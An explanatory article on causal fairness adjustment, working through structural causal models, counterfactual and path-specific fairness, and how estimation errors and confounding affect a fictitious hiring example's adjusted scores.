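# Estimating causal models from observational data to adjust individual scores for fairness

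## Causal models and individual fairness adjustments

Causal fairness adjustment is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning for correcting the scores that algorithms give people, for instance in hiring, lending and university admissions. Each method starts from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex whose influence on the score is under scrutiny. An analyst estimates how that attribute has affected a person's record, then works out what the person's score would be without the unfair part of that influence. The estimate comes from a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. Analysts usually fit these equations to observational data, which are records collected without an experiment, and errors in the fit carry over into the adjusted scores.

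Suppose that an employer ranks job applicants by predicted performance and builds the predictor from the files of past employees. Each file holds group membership A (1 for the disadvantaged group, 0 for everyone else), a test score M, a rating of earlier work experience L, and the performance rating Y that a supervisor gave after a year on the job. Suppose too that these equations describe how the values in the files arose:

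M = 50 − 4A + e_M

L = 20 − A + 0.5M + e_L

Y = 10 − 2A + 0.5M + 0.3L + e_Y

The numbers are fictitious. The structure follows a linear model that Chiappa and Gillam (2018) use to explain their method in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, with one background variable removed. Membership of the disadvantaged group lowers an applicant's test score by 4 points, for example because members went to worse schools. It lowers the experience rating by 1 point because members more often chose a branch of the trade that counts for less in the rating. Supervisors then rate members 2 points lower than non-members with the same test score and experience.

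Now a member of the disadvantaged group applies, with a test score of 52 and an experience rating of 47. The goal is to find what this applicant's predicted performance would be if group membership had not affected it. Removing A from the inputs does not achieve this, because the test score already includes the four-point loss, and any predictor that uses the score carries that loss into its prediction. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), the source of the field's best-known definition, discusses this remedy as "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it for that reason.

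### Structural causal models

The three equations, together with whatever determines A, form a structural causal model, in which each variable has one equation that gives it as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term (e_M, e_L or e_Y) stands for everything else that affects the variable. For an individual, it captures what is particular to that person, such as a talent for tests or a bad night before one. The numbers in front of the causes are called structural coefficients. The −4 in the first equation means that M falls by 4 when A goes up by one unit and the other causes of M stay fixed.

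The equals sign represents causation in one direction only. A and e_M determine M, so changing A changes M, but raising someone's test score (M) does not change their group membership (A). Some textbooks therefore write an arrow instead of the equals sign, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) note in *Causal Inference in Statistics*.

A causal graph shows the same structure without the numbers. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, which gives A → M, A → L, A → Y, M → L, M → Y and L → Y in the hiring example. M and L are mediators, meaning that the protected attribute A affects them and they affect the outcome Y. The descendants of A are the variables reachable from A by following arrows, here M, L and Y. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, stress that a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows. An arrow from A to L allows for a direct effect,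 which may be zero, whereas a missing arrow rules one out.

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Setting A = 0 in the hiring model, for instance, gives the test scores a population would have if nobody belonged to the disadvantaged group. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for one person if that person's protected attribute had been different.

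### Computing a counterfactual

The standard procedure has three steps, which Pearl and his co-authors call abduction, action and prediction. The equation for the test score is enough to illustrate all three.

1. Abduction: infer the applicant's noise from the record. The applicant has A = 1 and M = 52, so 52 = 50 − 4 + e_M, and e_M = 6.
2. Action: change the protected attribute, here from A = 1 to A = 0.
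3. Prediction: recompute the score with the new A and the old noise, which gives M = 50 − 0 + 6 = 56.

The model gives this applicant a counterfactual score of 56, rather than the non-member average of 50, because the applicant scored 6 points above what the equation gives for members and keeps those 6 points in the counterfactual world. A non-member who also scored 52 has a noise term of only 2, so the model puts this applicant 4 points ahead despite their equal test scores.

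When there are several equations, the analyst solves them in causal order, using the new M to compute the new L and then using both to make the new prediction of Y. The applicant has not yet worked for the employer, so e_Y cannot be inferred from the record, and the prediction uses its average of zero. Abduction, the first step, sometimes yields a probability distribution instead of a single number. This would happen if the file showed only whether the applicant had passed the test, because many values of e_M would fit that result.

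### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues turned this computation into a requirement on predictors. Write Ŷ for the prediction, X for the recorded variables other than A (here M and L), and U for the noise terms. Ŷ(a, U) is the prediction for a person with noise U when A takes the value a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record X = x, A = a,

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

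for all predictions y and for every other value a′ that A can take. In words, a person's prediction must have the same distribution in the actual world and in the one where the protected attribute differs. Both sides condition on the actual record, because the record is the evidence about who the person is.

The other features change along with A in the counterfactual world. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university applicant whose entrance exam score would also differ had the applicant been of the other sex, since the educational barriers might have been different. A predictor that reports M therefore fails the test, because it gives 52 in one world and 56 in the other. A predictor that reproduces Y perfectly also fails, because the supervisors' ratings depend on A and so its predictions do too.

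Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that do not descend from A. In the abduction step, the analyst infers the noise from the actual record, so the noise is the same whichever value of A is then imposed. The action step changes only A, and in the prediction step that change can affect only the descendants of A. Variables that do not descend from A therefore keep their distribution, and so does any function of them.

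In the hiring example, every recorded variable other than A descends from A, but the noise terms do not, because no arrow leads into them. In both worlds, the applicant's e_M is 6 and e_L is 47 − (20 − 1 + 26) = 2. A predictor built from these two noise terms satisfies the definition and still distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones. The mediators contribute indirectly, since the analyst needs them to calculate the noise.

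Kusner and colleagues tried this on survey data covering 21,790 American law students. They predicted college grades and entrance test scores from race and sex, took the residuals (the observed values minus the predicted ones) as estimates of the noise terms, and used the residuals to predict first-year law school grades. The typical prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the features. Some loss was to be expected, because the predictions were compared with grades that, under the paper's assumptions, race and sex had already affected.

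The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a predictor can also use a descendant of A if the influence of A cancels out. For example, M + 4A equals 56 for the applicant in both worlds. Leaving A out can therefore create unfairness that including it would prevent. In an example from Kusner and colleagues about a car insurer, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars, and members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive. In a linear version of this example, a regression of accidents on car colour alone is unfair to that race, while a regression on both colour and race is fair because the race term cancels the part of colour that race explains. Including A does not make an ordinary regression fair when A affects the outcome directly, as it does through the supervisors' 2 points.

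Causes of A also count as non-descendants, so the lemma lets a predictor use them. This can look odd: if race is protected, a predictor could still use the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues replied that the remedy is to add the mother's race to the protected attributes. Plečko and Bareinboim took this to mean that every cause of a protected attribute must be protected and measured, a very demanding condition. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, rejects that reading in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* and accepts blame for a confusing paragraph. He considers the choice of protected attributes a value judgement that comes before the definition.

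### Individuals and averages

Requiring only that the protected attribute have no effect on average would be easier, but Kusner and colleagues object that this rule would permit a system that strongly favours half of the people and strongly harms the other half. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives an equation that behaves this way. The prediction is either 0 or 1, and there are two equally common types of people, who differ in their noise term U.

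| | Prediction if A = 0 | Prediction if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People with U = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People with U = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The average effect of A is zero, yet every person would get the opposite prediction if A were different. Even an experiment that assigned A at random would not reveal this, because half the predictions would be positive in each arm. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two rates that count the switches in each direction separately, so they don't cancel out: the share of negative predictions that turn positive in the counterfactual world, and the share of positive predictions that turn negative. Both would be 100% here, but computing them requires a model that supplies each person's counterfactual.

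The hiring equations rule out this pattern because they apply the same −4 to every member. This uniform effect is an assumption about people, and the average effect in a data set cannot confirm it.

Demographic parity is also a group criterion, requiring predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. Silva shows that a predictor can satisfy it without being counterfactually fair. Two groups can have the same distribution of scores even if some people would have scored quite differently as members of the other group.

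### Removing only the unfair routes

Counterfactual fairness depends on the total effect of A, so it can miss separate effects that cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up in which women perform one unit better than men at their tasks, pay rises one for one with performance, and the executive who sets salaries adds one unit to men's salaries. The two effects cancel for every employee, so each woman earns exactly what she would have earned as a man. The salaries are therefore counterfactually fair, even though the executive directly discriminates against women.

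The opposite problem arises when part of the effect seems legitimate. In autumn 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Departments admitted men and women at roughly equal rates, but women applied more often to the selective ones. Chiappa and Gillam argue that an effect of sex through choice of department is not unfair. Loftus and colleagues are less sure, and point out that the statisticians who first analysed the figures blamed women's "socialisation and education" for the choices. Mathematics can't settle this disagreement, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that path-specific fairness leaves institutions to decide which paths are admissible.

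Under the path-specific version of the definition, which Chiappa and Gillam proposed, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different only along the unfair routes. Suppose the employer considers both the supervisors' markdown and the effect of A on the test score unfair, but accepts the effect of A on experience as the result of a free choice of trade. The analyst then sets A to 0 in the equations for M and Y and leaves it at 1 in the equation for L. The experience rating still rises a little because of the change in M, which is one of its causes. The unfair routes are therefore A → Y, A → M → Y and A → M → L → Y, and the only route treated as fair is A → L → Y.

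A path-specific effect is the part of A's effect that runs along a chosen set of routes. The adjusted score is the prediction with the effect along the unfair routes removed, and the adjustment is the adjusted score minus the unadjusted prediction. With the coefficients above, the adjustment is 4.6 points for a member of the disadvantaged group.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, describe a general procedure that goes through the variables in causal order, passing on the counterfactual value along the chosen routes and the actual value along all others. In their college admissions example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both a student's real preparation and the test score. To remove only the part of race's effect on the score that reflects test coaching or a biased test, they recompute the score from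 the counterfactual opportunities and the actual preparation. If the chosen routes include every route from A to the decision, the result is the ordinary counterfactual.

Kusner and colleagues had sketched a coarser path-dependent definition, which holds a variable at its recorded value only if the variable lies on no unfair path. In the hiring example, L lies on the unfair path A → M → L → Y, so their definition would remove the accepted effect on experience along with the unfair effects. Separating the two requires a rule that treats each arrow separately.

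### Where the equations and the data come from

The equations are much older than their use in fairness. Around 1920, the geneticist Sewall Wright put coefficients on the arrows of causal diagrams, a technique called path analysis. In 1943, the economist Trygve Haavelmo introduced the idea of representing an intervention by modifying an equation. Econometricians developed structural equation models in the 1940s and 1950s. Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework most of the fairness literature uses, called his theory of counterfactuals "structural" in their honour.

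The simplest way to learn a coefficient such as the −4 would be an experiment. If a researcher could assign A at random, the assignment would be unrelated to any other cause of test scores, and the difference between the two group means would estimate the effect. Nobody can randomly assign race or sex. The closest alternative is a field experiment that randomises the names on job applications, which changes how an employer perceives an applicant's race (whether race as a whole can be a cause is a separate dispute). Such a study can detect whether the person reading the application marks the applicant down, but it does not measure any effect of race on the years of schooling behind the test score.

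Plečko and Bareinboim note that most fairness analysts have only observational data, like the employer's file, in which group membership, schooling and everything else were observed rather than set by experiment. They cite a theorem that such data alone almost never determine the distribution of counterfactuals, however large the sample. The analyst therefore has to add assumptions about the graph and the equations.

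## How coefficients enter a person's adjusted score

In the hiring example, a member of the disadvantaged group gains 4.6 points when A → Y and A → M count as unfair and A → L counts as fair. To see which coefficients produce this figure, write the performance equation with letters in place of numbers:

Y = b0 + tA + bM + gL + e_Y

The intercept b0 is 10, and the supervisors' markdown t is −2. One extra point of test score adds b (0.5) to performance, and one extra point of experience adds g (0.3). Two coefficients from the other equations also matter: a, the effect of A on M (−4), and h, the effect of M on L (0.5).

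### Adding up the unfair routes

Each route from A to Y contributes the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Membership lowers the test score by 4 points, and each test point adds 0.5 points of performance, so the route A → M → Y lowers a member's performance by 2 points. The unfair effect is the sum of the contributions from the three unfair routes.

| Unfair route | Product | Value |
|---|---|---|
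| A → Y | t | −2 |
| A → M → Y | ab | −4 × 0.5 = −2 |
| A → M → L → Y | ahg | −4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.6 |
| Total | t + a(b + gh) | −4.6 |

*Non-Parametric Path Analysis in Structural Causal Models* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) traces this practice of multiplying coefficients along each route and summing the products to Sewall Wright's path analysis. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) applies it to a model with the same three unfair routes and obtains the same expression.

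The third route includes the arrows M → L and L → Y, although nobody objects to them. A good test score may well help a person get better jobs, and experience may well improve performance. Chiappa and Gillam point out that such arrows carry unfairness only because A → M, earlier in the route, is unfair.

### From the effect to one applicant's score

An applicant with A = 1, a test score of 48 and an experience rating of 44 has an unadjusted prediction of 10 − 2 + 0.5 × 48 + 0.3 × 44 = 45.2. Subtracting the unfair effect of −4.6 gives an adjusted score of 49.8.

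Chiappa and Gillam also describe a second way to get there, which recomputes the applicant's record from the residuals:

1. Find the residuals. The equation for M gives 46 for a member, so the applicant's residual is 2. The equation for L gives 20 − 1 + 0.5 × 48 = 43, so the residual there is 1.
2. Correct the test score. With A = 0 and the same residual, M becomes 50 + 2 = 52.
3. Correct the experience rating. A stays at 1 in this equation, because A → L is fair, but the corrected test score replaces the old one. L becomes 20 − 1 + 0.5 × 52 + 1 = 46.
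4. Predict performance with A = 0 and the corrected values: 10 + 0.5 × 52 + 0.3 × 46 = 49.8.

The two methods agree for every member of the group. The intercept and the residual are the same before and after the correction, so the corrected test score is simply M − a (48 + 4 in this case). The corrected experience rating is likewise L − ha (44 + 2). Putting both into the performance equation with A = 0 gives

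b0 + b(M − a) + g(L − ha) = b0 + bM + gL − a(b + gh)

Subtracting the effect from the unadjusted prediction gives

(b0 + t + bM + gL) − (t + a(b + gh)) = b0 + bM + gL − a(b + gh)

Members average 42 on the experience rating L, and non-members average 45. Membership lowers L by two points through the test score and by one point through the choice of trade, which the employer accepts as fair. Step 3 therefore adds only two points to a member's rating.

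One advantage of this procedure is that it keeps the applicant's own residuals of 2 and 1, whereas methods that constrain the coefficients during fitting may have to average over M and L. Loftus and colleagues describe the procedure as adding "corrections" to a causal model and suggest building the predictor from fair latent variables instead.

These steps contain two misprints in both Chiappa and Gillam's preprint and the conference version that Chiappa published alone in 2019. The formula for the residual of L begins with the intercept instead of the observed value of L, so for this applicant it would give −3 instead of 1. The text also lists A's coefficients on M and L as the terms to remove, while the displayed equations correctly remove its coefficients on M and Y. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, print the residuals correctly for a similar model.

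### Why the direct effect cancels

The final expression for the adjusted score, b0 + bM + gL − a(b + gh), does not contain t. The unadjusted prediction includes the supervisors' markdown, but the analyst subtracts it as part of the effect, so it drops out.

If an analyst wrongly sets the markdown t at 3 points instead of 2 but has every other coefficient right, the applicant's unadjusted prediction falls to 44.2 and the adjustment grows to 5.6, so the adjusted score is still 49.8. A non-member's prediction does not contain t either, because A = 0. An error in t alone therefore does not affect who gets the job, but it does distort any report of how large the discrimination was. Because the adjustment depends on t and the adjusted score does not, the two have different standard errors.

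An error in *a* has the opposite consequence. If the analyst estimates the effect on test scores as −5 instead of −4, each group member's adjusted score rises by *b* + *gh* = 0.65 points, and every member moves up relative to every non-member.

The analyst has to include A when fitting the performance equation, even though its coefficient later cancels, because otherwise b and g absorb part of the markdown. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) show this in a simulation in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*. The outcome fell by 1 for each unit of the protected attribute and rose by 1 for each unit of two other variables, both correlated with it. When they trained a predictor with a heavy penalty on any direct response to the protected attribute, its weights on the other two variables dropped from about 1 to about 0.5, because the two variables were now serving as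 proxies for the attribute. In the hiring example, distorted values of b and g would carry over into the adjusted score.

### Other judgements about the routes

An applicant's score depends on which routes are judged unfair. A's direct effect on L, written d, is −1.

| Unfair arrows from A | Unfair effect | M and L used | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y only | t = −2 | 48 and 44 | 47.2 |
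| A → Y and A → M | t + a(b + gh) = −4.6 | 52 and 46 | 49.8 |
| A → Y, A → M and A → L | t + a(b + gh) + dg = −4.9 | 52 and 47 | 50.1 |

If the direct route is unfair and the mediated route is legitimate, the record needs no correction, and the analyst sets A to 0 in the performance equation. The applicant then gets 47.2, the same as a non-member with the same test score and experience. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) presents this view of the two routes as the usual one in applications.

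If A → L is unfair as well, the applicant also gets back the experience point lost through the choice of trade. That point is worth only 0.3 in predicted performance, while correcting the test score is worth 2.6, so the decision about trade affects the adjusted score much less. With a larger g or d, the choice of trade could easily have mattered more than the test score.

Whether t cancels also depends on these judgements. If the employer considered the supervisors' lower ratings justified and objected only to A → M, the markdown would stay in the prediction. The adjusted score would then be 45.2 + 2.6 = 47.8, and an error in t would directly affect it.

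Unfairness can also enter a route after its first arrow. Chiappa and Isaac give the example of a college that lowers admission rates in the departments that women tend to choose. Even if women choose freely, the college's response is unfair, and this makes the whole route from sex through department to admission unfair. An employer would do the same in hiring by giving little weight to experience in the branches of the trade that members prefer. The amount to remove is still the product of the coefficients along the route, wherever on the route the unfairness lies.

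### The same adjustment for everyone in the group

The unfair effect, t + a(b + gh), does not include M, L or any residual. Oneto and Chiappa's version of the correction multiplies a sum of coefficient products by the change in A, which is the same for all members of the group, so an applicant with a test score of 30 and one with a score of 70 both gain 4.6 points.

The adjustment therefore only moves one group relative to the other and never changes the order of applicants within a group. Before the adjustment, the applicant with scores of 48 and 44 is 2 points behind a non-member with the same record. Afterwards, the applicant is 2.6 points ahead, because the model treats a member's 48 on the test as equivalent to a non-member's 52.

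The linear equations give every member the same correction, and 4.6 points will be the wrong amount for some of them. If the effect on test scores works through worse schools, a member who attended a good school lost less than 4 points but still gets the full correction, while a member who attended an especially bad school gets too little.

Non-members keep their predictions here because the analyst sets A to the baseline value, A = 0, along the unfair routes. Sometimes neither group is a natural baseline. Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley admissions data so that decisions favoured men and disfavoured women. Since the bias affected both sexes, they averaged over the values of A in the population. Their predictor matched 67.1% of the decisions in the test data, close to the 67.9% from department choice alone. A predictor that also used sex matched 71.6%, so the correction had removed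 the direct effect of sex and little other predictive information.

In a linear model, averaging subtracts the same constant from every adjusted score. If 40% of the hiring applicants were members, the constant would be 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.84. Members would gain 2.76 points and non-members would lose 1.84, which closes the same gap of 4.6. The ranking would not change, but who passes a fixed cut-off could. With a pass mark of 48, the applicant passes with 49.8 under the first baseline and fails with 47.96 under the second.

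### When the attribute and a mediator interact

Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose that supervisors give less credit for test ability when they rate members, so that each point of M adds 0.4 to a member's rating and 0.5 to a non-member's. The performance equation gets an extra term:

Y = 10 + 2.6A + 0.5M − 0.1AM + 0.3L + e_Y

With these numbers, the direct effect on a member is 2.6 − 0.1M, which is still −2 at the average test score of 46. The effect through the test score is still −2.6, because the recomputation sets A to 0 in the performance equation, where each point of M then adds 0.5. The two effects add up to −0.1M, so the adjustment is a tenth of the applicant's test score.

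| Member's test score | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| 40 | 4.0 |
| 46 (average) | 4.6 |
| 48 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 6.0 |

The two methods now give different results. The average unfair effect is still −4.6, and subtracting it from everyone's prediction would leave a member with a score of 60 short by 1.4 points. Chiappa and Isaac note that the two methods are not equivalent in non-linear models. Recomputing the score still works because it uses the applicant's own values. When the record does not determine the noise terms exactly, Oneto and Chiappa draw many values consistent with it, recompute the score for each, and take the average.

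The interaction can also change the order within the group. The applicant with M = 48 and L = 44 now has a lower unadjusted prediction than a member with M = 44 and L = 50 (45.0 versus 45.2), but a higher adjusted score (49.8 versus 49.6).

An interaction makes it harder to say how much each route contributes. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) uses a decomposition by Tyler VanderWeele that includes a separate interaction term. This term is the change in the direct effect when the mediator moves from one group's level to the other's. In the hiring example, the direct effect is −2.4 at the non-members' average score of 50 and −2.0 at the members' average of 46, so the interaction term is 0.4. The unfair effect of −4.6 is the sum of this term, −2.4 for the direct route, and −2.6 for the routes through M.

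Plečko proposes testing whether the interaction term differs from zero and using the simpler decomposition if the test finds no significant difference. This makes sense for describing a population, but it is a weaker reason to give everyone the same adjustment. The average interaction here is only 0.4 points because the groups' average test scores are only 4 points apart. Individuals' scores differ by far more, and their adjustments range from 4.0 to 6.0 in the table above. A test on the average could easily miss an interaction that substantially changes the adjustments of people with extreme scores.

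Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can drop the direct effect of A and also reproduce the mediator's influence on the outcome only if A and the mediator do not interact. In the hiring example, a point of test score is worth 0.4 for members and 0.5 for non-members, but a predictor that does not respond directly to A has to use one value for both groups. Setting A to 0 selects 0.5, which is right if supervisors undervalue members' ability but questionable if the test is less informative about how members will perform.

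### Continuous attributes such as age

So far, A has had two values, and the adjustment has depended on the contrast between them. An attribute such as age has many pairs of values to compare. Oneto and Chiappa observe that researchers had mostly divided continuous attributes into categories. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), for instance, divides defendants at age 30 in a study of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. This places a 31-year-old in the same group as a 60-year-old but in a different group from a 29-year-old.

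A linear model does not need categories. Kuroki (2017), in *Counterfactual Reasoning with Disjunctive Knowledge in a Linear Structural Equation Model*, notes that a small change in the cause has the same effect at every starting point. This effect equals the product of the coefficients along each causal route from the cause to the outcome, summed over all routes. The analyst multiplies this sum by the difference between the person's age and a reference age. In non-linear models, the effect of a small change depends on the starting point, so one number is not enough.

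Edström and colleagues replace the contrast with a derivative, the rate at which the outcome changes with age. For each route, they take the derivative of every variable with respect to the one before it and multiply these derivatives, following the chain rule. In a linear model the derivatives are just the coefficients, so the route A → M → Y again gives ab. Their definition of a fair predictor requires this product to be zero along every unfair route, at all ages and for all values of the noise. Along the fair routes, the predictor's derivatives must match those of the process that generated the data. Checking contrasts instead would require comparing pairs of ages, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of ages.

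They tried this on the COMPAS data with race, sex and age as protected attributes, keeping age as a continuous variable. They counted the direct effects of these attributes as unfair, and effects through prior offences and the seriousness of the charge as fair. They trained a neural network to predict reoffending, then retrained it with penalties for direct effects and for departures from the original network's fair influences. All the fairness methods they compared reduced accuracy. The version that weighted the two penalties equally preserved the fair influences best, but left slightly more of the direct effects in place. Because they measured fair influences against those in the original network, the result shows how well the method copies that network's estimates, not whether those estimates were causally correct.

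To calculate a person's adjusted score from a derivative, the analyst also needs a reference age. Suppose supervisors mark down older workers by 0.01 × (age − 30)² points, compared with 30-year-olds who have the same record. A 50-year-old loses 4 points. At age 50, the markdown grows by 0.4 points a year, and multiplying this rate by 20 years would give an adjustment of 8 points, twice the true loss. The analyst has to add up the changing rate from age 30 to 50, which gives the correct 4. With a reference age of 40, the adjustment would be 3 points. Zhang and Bareinboim suggest drawing the reference value at random from the attribute's distribution in the population, to avoid choosing a single value in non-linear models.

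## When a regression coefficient measures a causal effect

The employer in the hiring example has to estimate the coefficients from the files of past employees. The usual tool is regression, which finds the coefficients that best predict one variable from others. Suppose a regression of Y on A, M and L gives M a coefficient of 0.5. This means that among employees of the same group with the same experience rating, those with one more test point had performance ratings 0.5 points higher on average. Interpreting 0.5 as the structural coefficient b is a stronger claim, that an employee's own rating would rise by 0.5 if that employee's test score rose by a point. Computing adjusted scores relies on the stronger claim, because it involves changing a person's test score and predicting what follows.

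To see when the two numbers agree, average both sides of the performance equation over all people with the same A, M and L:

E[Y | A, M, L] = 10 − 2A + 0.5M + 0.3L + E[e_Y | A, M, L]

Here the regression estimates E[Y | A, M, L], the average performance of people with given values of A, M and L. The last term is their average noise. If it is the same for every combination of A, M and L, the regression recovers the structural coefficients. If people with high test scores also tend to have high noise, the estimated coefficient on the test score includes that difference in noise. The same condition must hold for the equations for M and L.

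An analyst can't use the residuals to check whether the true noise is uncorrelated with the variables in the regression. Least squares, the standard fitting method, chooses coefficients that make the residuals uncorrelated with those variables, even when the true noise is correlated with them. The analyst has to justify the assumption with premises about how the data arose.

### Complete lists of causes

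An equation has to list every direct cause that is related to the causes already in it. A supervisor's mood on the day of the rating can stay in the noise, because it has nothing to do with the employee's group, test score or experience. Experience itself cannot. If the employer's file had no experience rating, the analyst would in effect be fitting the performance equation with the equation for L substituted into it:

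Y = 16 − 2.3A + 0.65M + (0.3e_L + e_Y)

The 0.65 is a correct causal effect, since it combines the two routes by which a test point raises performance. The coefficient on A is the problem, because it now includes the 0.3 points that members lose through their choice of trade, which the employer accepts as fair. The unfair effect therefore comes out as −2.3 − 4 × 0.65 = −4.9, and every member gains 0.3 points too many.

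This premise matters mainly for t, because the coefficient on A includes the effect of any route from A to Y that the analyst has not listed. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the shorter file. They would have to think of experience, record it, and see the coefficient on A change from −2.3 to −2.

### Hidden common causes

Unmeasured confounding means that two variables in the model share a cause that is missing from the data. How it biases the estimates depends on which two variables are involved.

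For the protected attribute A, the estimate of *a* is the gap in average test scores between the groups. Suppose the disadvantaged group is a religious minority concentrated in one poor region. Being born there makes a person more likely to grow up in the minority religion and also more likely to attend a weak school, whatever their religion. The region then causes part of the 4-point gap, and belonging to the majority would not have raised a member's score by that part. Assuming that A shares no hidden cause with M, L or Y rules out this bias in all three coefficients on A (*a*, d and t). The analyst cannot test this assumption with the data, because a dataset in which region produces the whole gap can look identical to one in which A does. If the data include the region, the analyst can add it to each equation.

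Kusner and colleagues remark in passing that they expect demographic attributes to be unconfounded. That is reasonable for sex at birth, which is nearly random, but much less so for race. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that in America and many other Western nations a child's race is correlated with the family's education, its socioeconomic status and the neighbourhood of birth. Each of these is likely to affect almost anything a researcher measures later in life.

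A hidden common cause of a mediator and the outcome can also bias the coefficients, even if a researcher could assign A at random. Suppose that diligent people score higher on the test and also perform better at work. The coefficient on M then includes some of the effect of diligence, so b is too high. The estimate of t is also wrong, because members and non-members with the same score differ in diligence. A member who scores 48 is 2 points above what the model predicts for members, while a non-member who scores 48 is 2 points below what it predicts for non-members. Among people with equal scores, members are therefore more diligent on average. Their diligence raises their ratings and hides part of the supervisors' markdown, so the discrimination looks smaller than it is. Hidden common causes of L and Y similarly distort g, and those of M and L distort h. Data on the recorded variables cannot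 rule out any of these hidden causes.

Researchers in public health face the same difficulty and often cite four conditions from VanderWeele. The first three are that there is no uncontrolled confounding between exposure and outcome, between mediator and outcome, or between exposure and mediator. The fourth is that the exposure does not affect any variable that confounds the mediator and the outcome. *Associations of COVID-19 Hospitalizations, ICU Admissions, and Mortality* examined whether air pollution explained differences between Black and white residents of Louisiana's industrial corridor. It treated the fourth condition as the hardest to meet, because long-standing racialization may introduce uncontrolled factors. It considered the other three met after checking for significant associations among the exposure, mediator and outcome. Those checks do not justify that conclusion, because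 they cannot detect a common cause that is missing from the data.

*The mediating role of systemic inflammation and moderating role of racialization*, a paper on differences in dementia, gives an example of the fourth problem. A variant of the APOE gene is more common among Black participants of African ancestry, and it is associated with both inflammation (the mediator) and dementia (the outcome). In the hiring example, the test score is in the same position relative to experience, because A affects M, and M affects both L and Y. An analyst who studied L as the only mediator would violate the fourth condition. The employer's analysis avoids this by also including M as a mediator.

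### Comparable values in both groups

The coefficient t compares members and non-members who have the same test score and the same experience rating, so such people have to exist. If every member scored below 45 and every non-member above 55, there would be no one to compare. Regression software would still report a value for t by extending each group's straight line across the gap, where there are no observations to check whether the relationship is linear.

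The estimate of the direct effect *d* on experience has the same weakness, because it compares the groups at equal test scores. The estimate of *a* does not, because it needs only the two averages. Overlap is easier to check than the premises about hidden causes, because the analyst can plot M and L for each group and see where the groups overlap. With many variables, though, two groups can overlap on each one separately and still have few members and non-members who are alike on all of them.

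### Identifying the effect along chosen routes

A quantity is identified if the distribution of the observed data, together with stated assumptions, determines its value. A path-specific effect is harder to identify than a total effect because it combines outcomes under two values of A, which nobody can observe together. In a graph with only A → M → Y and A → Y, the direct effect involves how people would perform (Y) if A were 1 on the arrow to Y but their test scores (M) stayed at what they would be if A were 0.

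Chiappa and Gillam give the usual assumption that gets around this, called sequential ignorability. Write Y(a, m) for a person's performance if A were set to a and M to m, and M(a′) for the person's test score if A were a′. The assumption is that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′). The analyst can then combine two distributions that the data do supply:

P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ_m P(Y = y | A = a, M = m) × P(M = m | A = a′)

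The first factor comes from people with A = a, and the second from people with A = a′. A hidden common cause of M and Y would break the independence. Even if there is no such cause, no experiment could confirm the independence directly, because it relates what would happen to a person in one group to what would happen to the same person in the other.

For the unfair routes in the hiring example, the calculation extends to L. It uses members' test scores, which average 46. Non-members with those test scores have an average experience of 20 + 0.5 × 46 = 43. Members with those test scores and that experience have an average performance of 10 − 2 + 23 + 12.9 = 43.9. Non-members' performance averages 48.5, and the difference of −4.6 matches the sum of the effects along the three routes. The calculation also requires overlap, meaning that some non-members must have test scores like those of members.

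Chiappa and Gillam summarise a graphical test by Ilya Shpitser for whether an effect can still be computed when there are hidden common causes. The analyst sorts the variables that come after A into districts, which are sets of variables connected by hidden common causes, directly or through a chain. A variable with no hidden common causes forms a district by itself. A district is "recanting" if a route under study and a route outside the study both start with an arrow from A into it. If any district is recanting, the effect is not identified. The table shows the results of this test for the hiring graph, assuming that A has no hidden common causes.

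| Variables with a hidden common cause | Effect along the three unfair routes | Effect along A → Y only |
|---|---|---|
| None | Identified | Identified |
| M and Y | Identified | Not identified |
| L and Y | Not identified | Not identified |
| M and L | Not identified | Identified |

In the row for M and Y, the two variables form one district. The arrows A → M and A → Y both lead into it and both begin unfair routes, so the district is not recanting for the effect along the unfair routes. If only the effect along A → Y is under study, the district is recanting, because A → M begins a route that is not being studied.

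Suppose diligence raises the fitted coefficient on M from 0.5 to 0.6. Members have 4 points more test noise than non-members with the same score, so the fitted coefficient on A shifts by 4 × 0.1, from −2 to −1.6. An employer who wanted to remove only the markdown would remove too little. But the errors cancel for the three unfair routes together: −1.6 − 4 × (0.6 + 0.15) = −4.6. With a hidden common cause of L and Y, the errors do not cancel, because the district mixes the fair arrow A → L with the unfair arrow A → Y. If that cause raised g by 0.1, the estimate would be −4.5 instead of −4.6.

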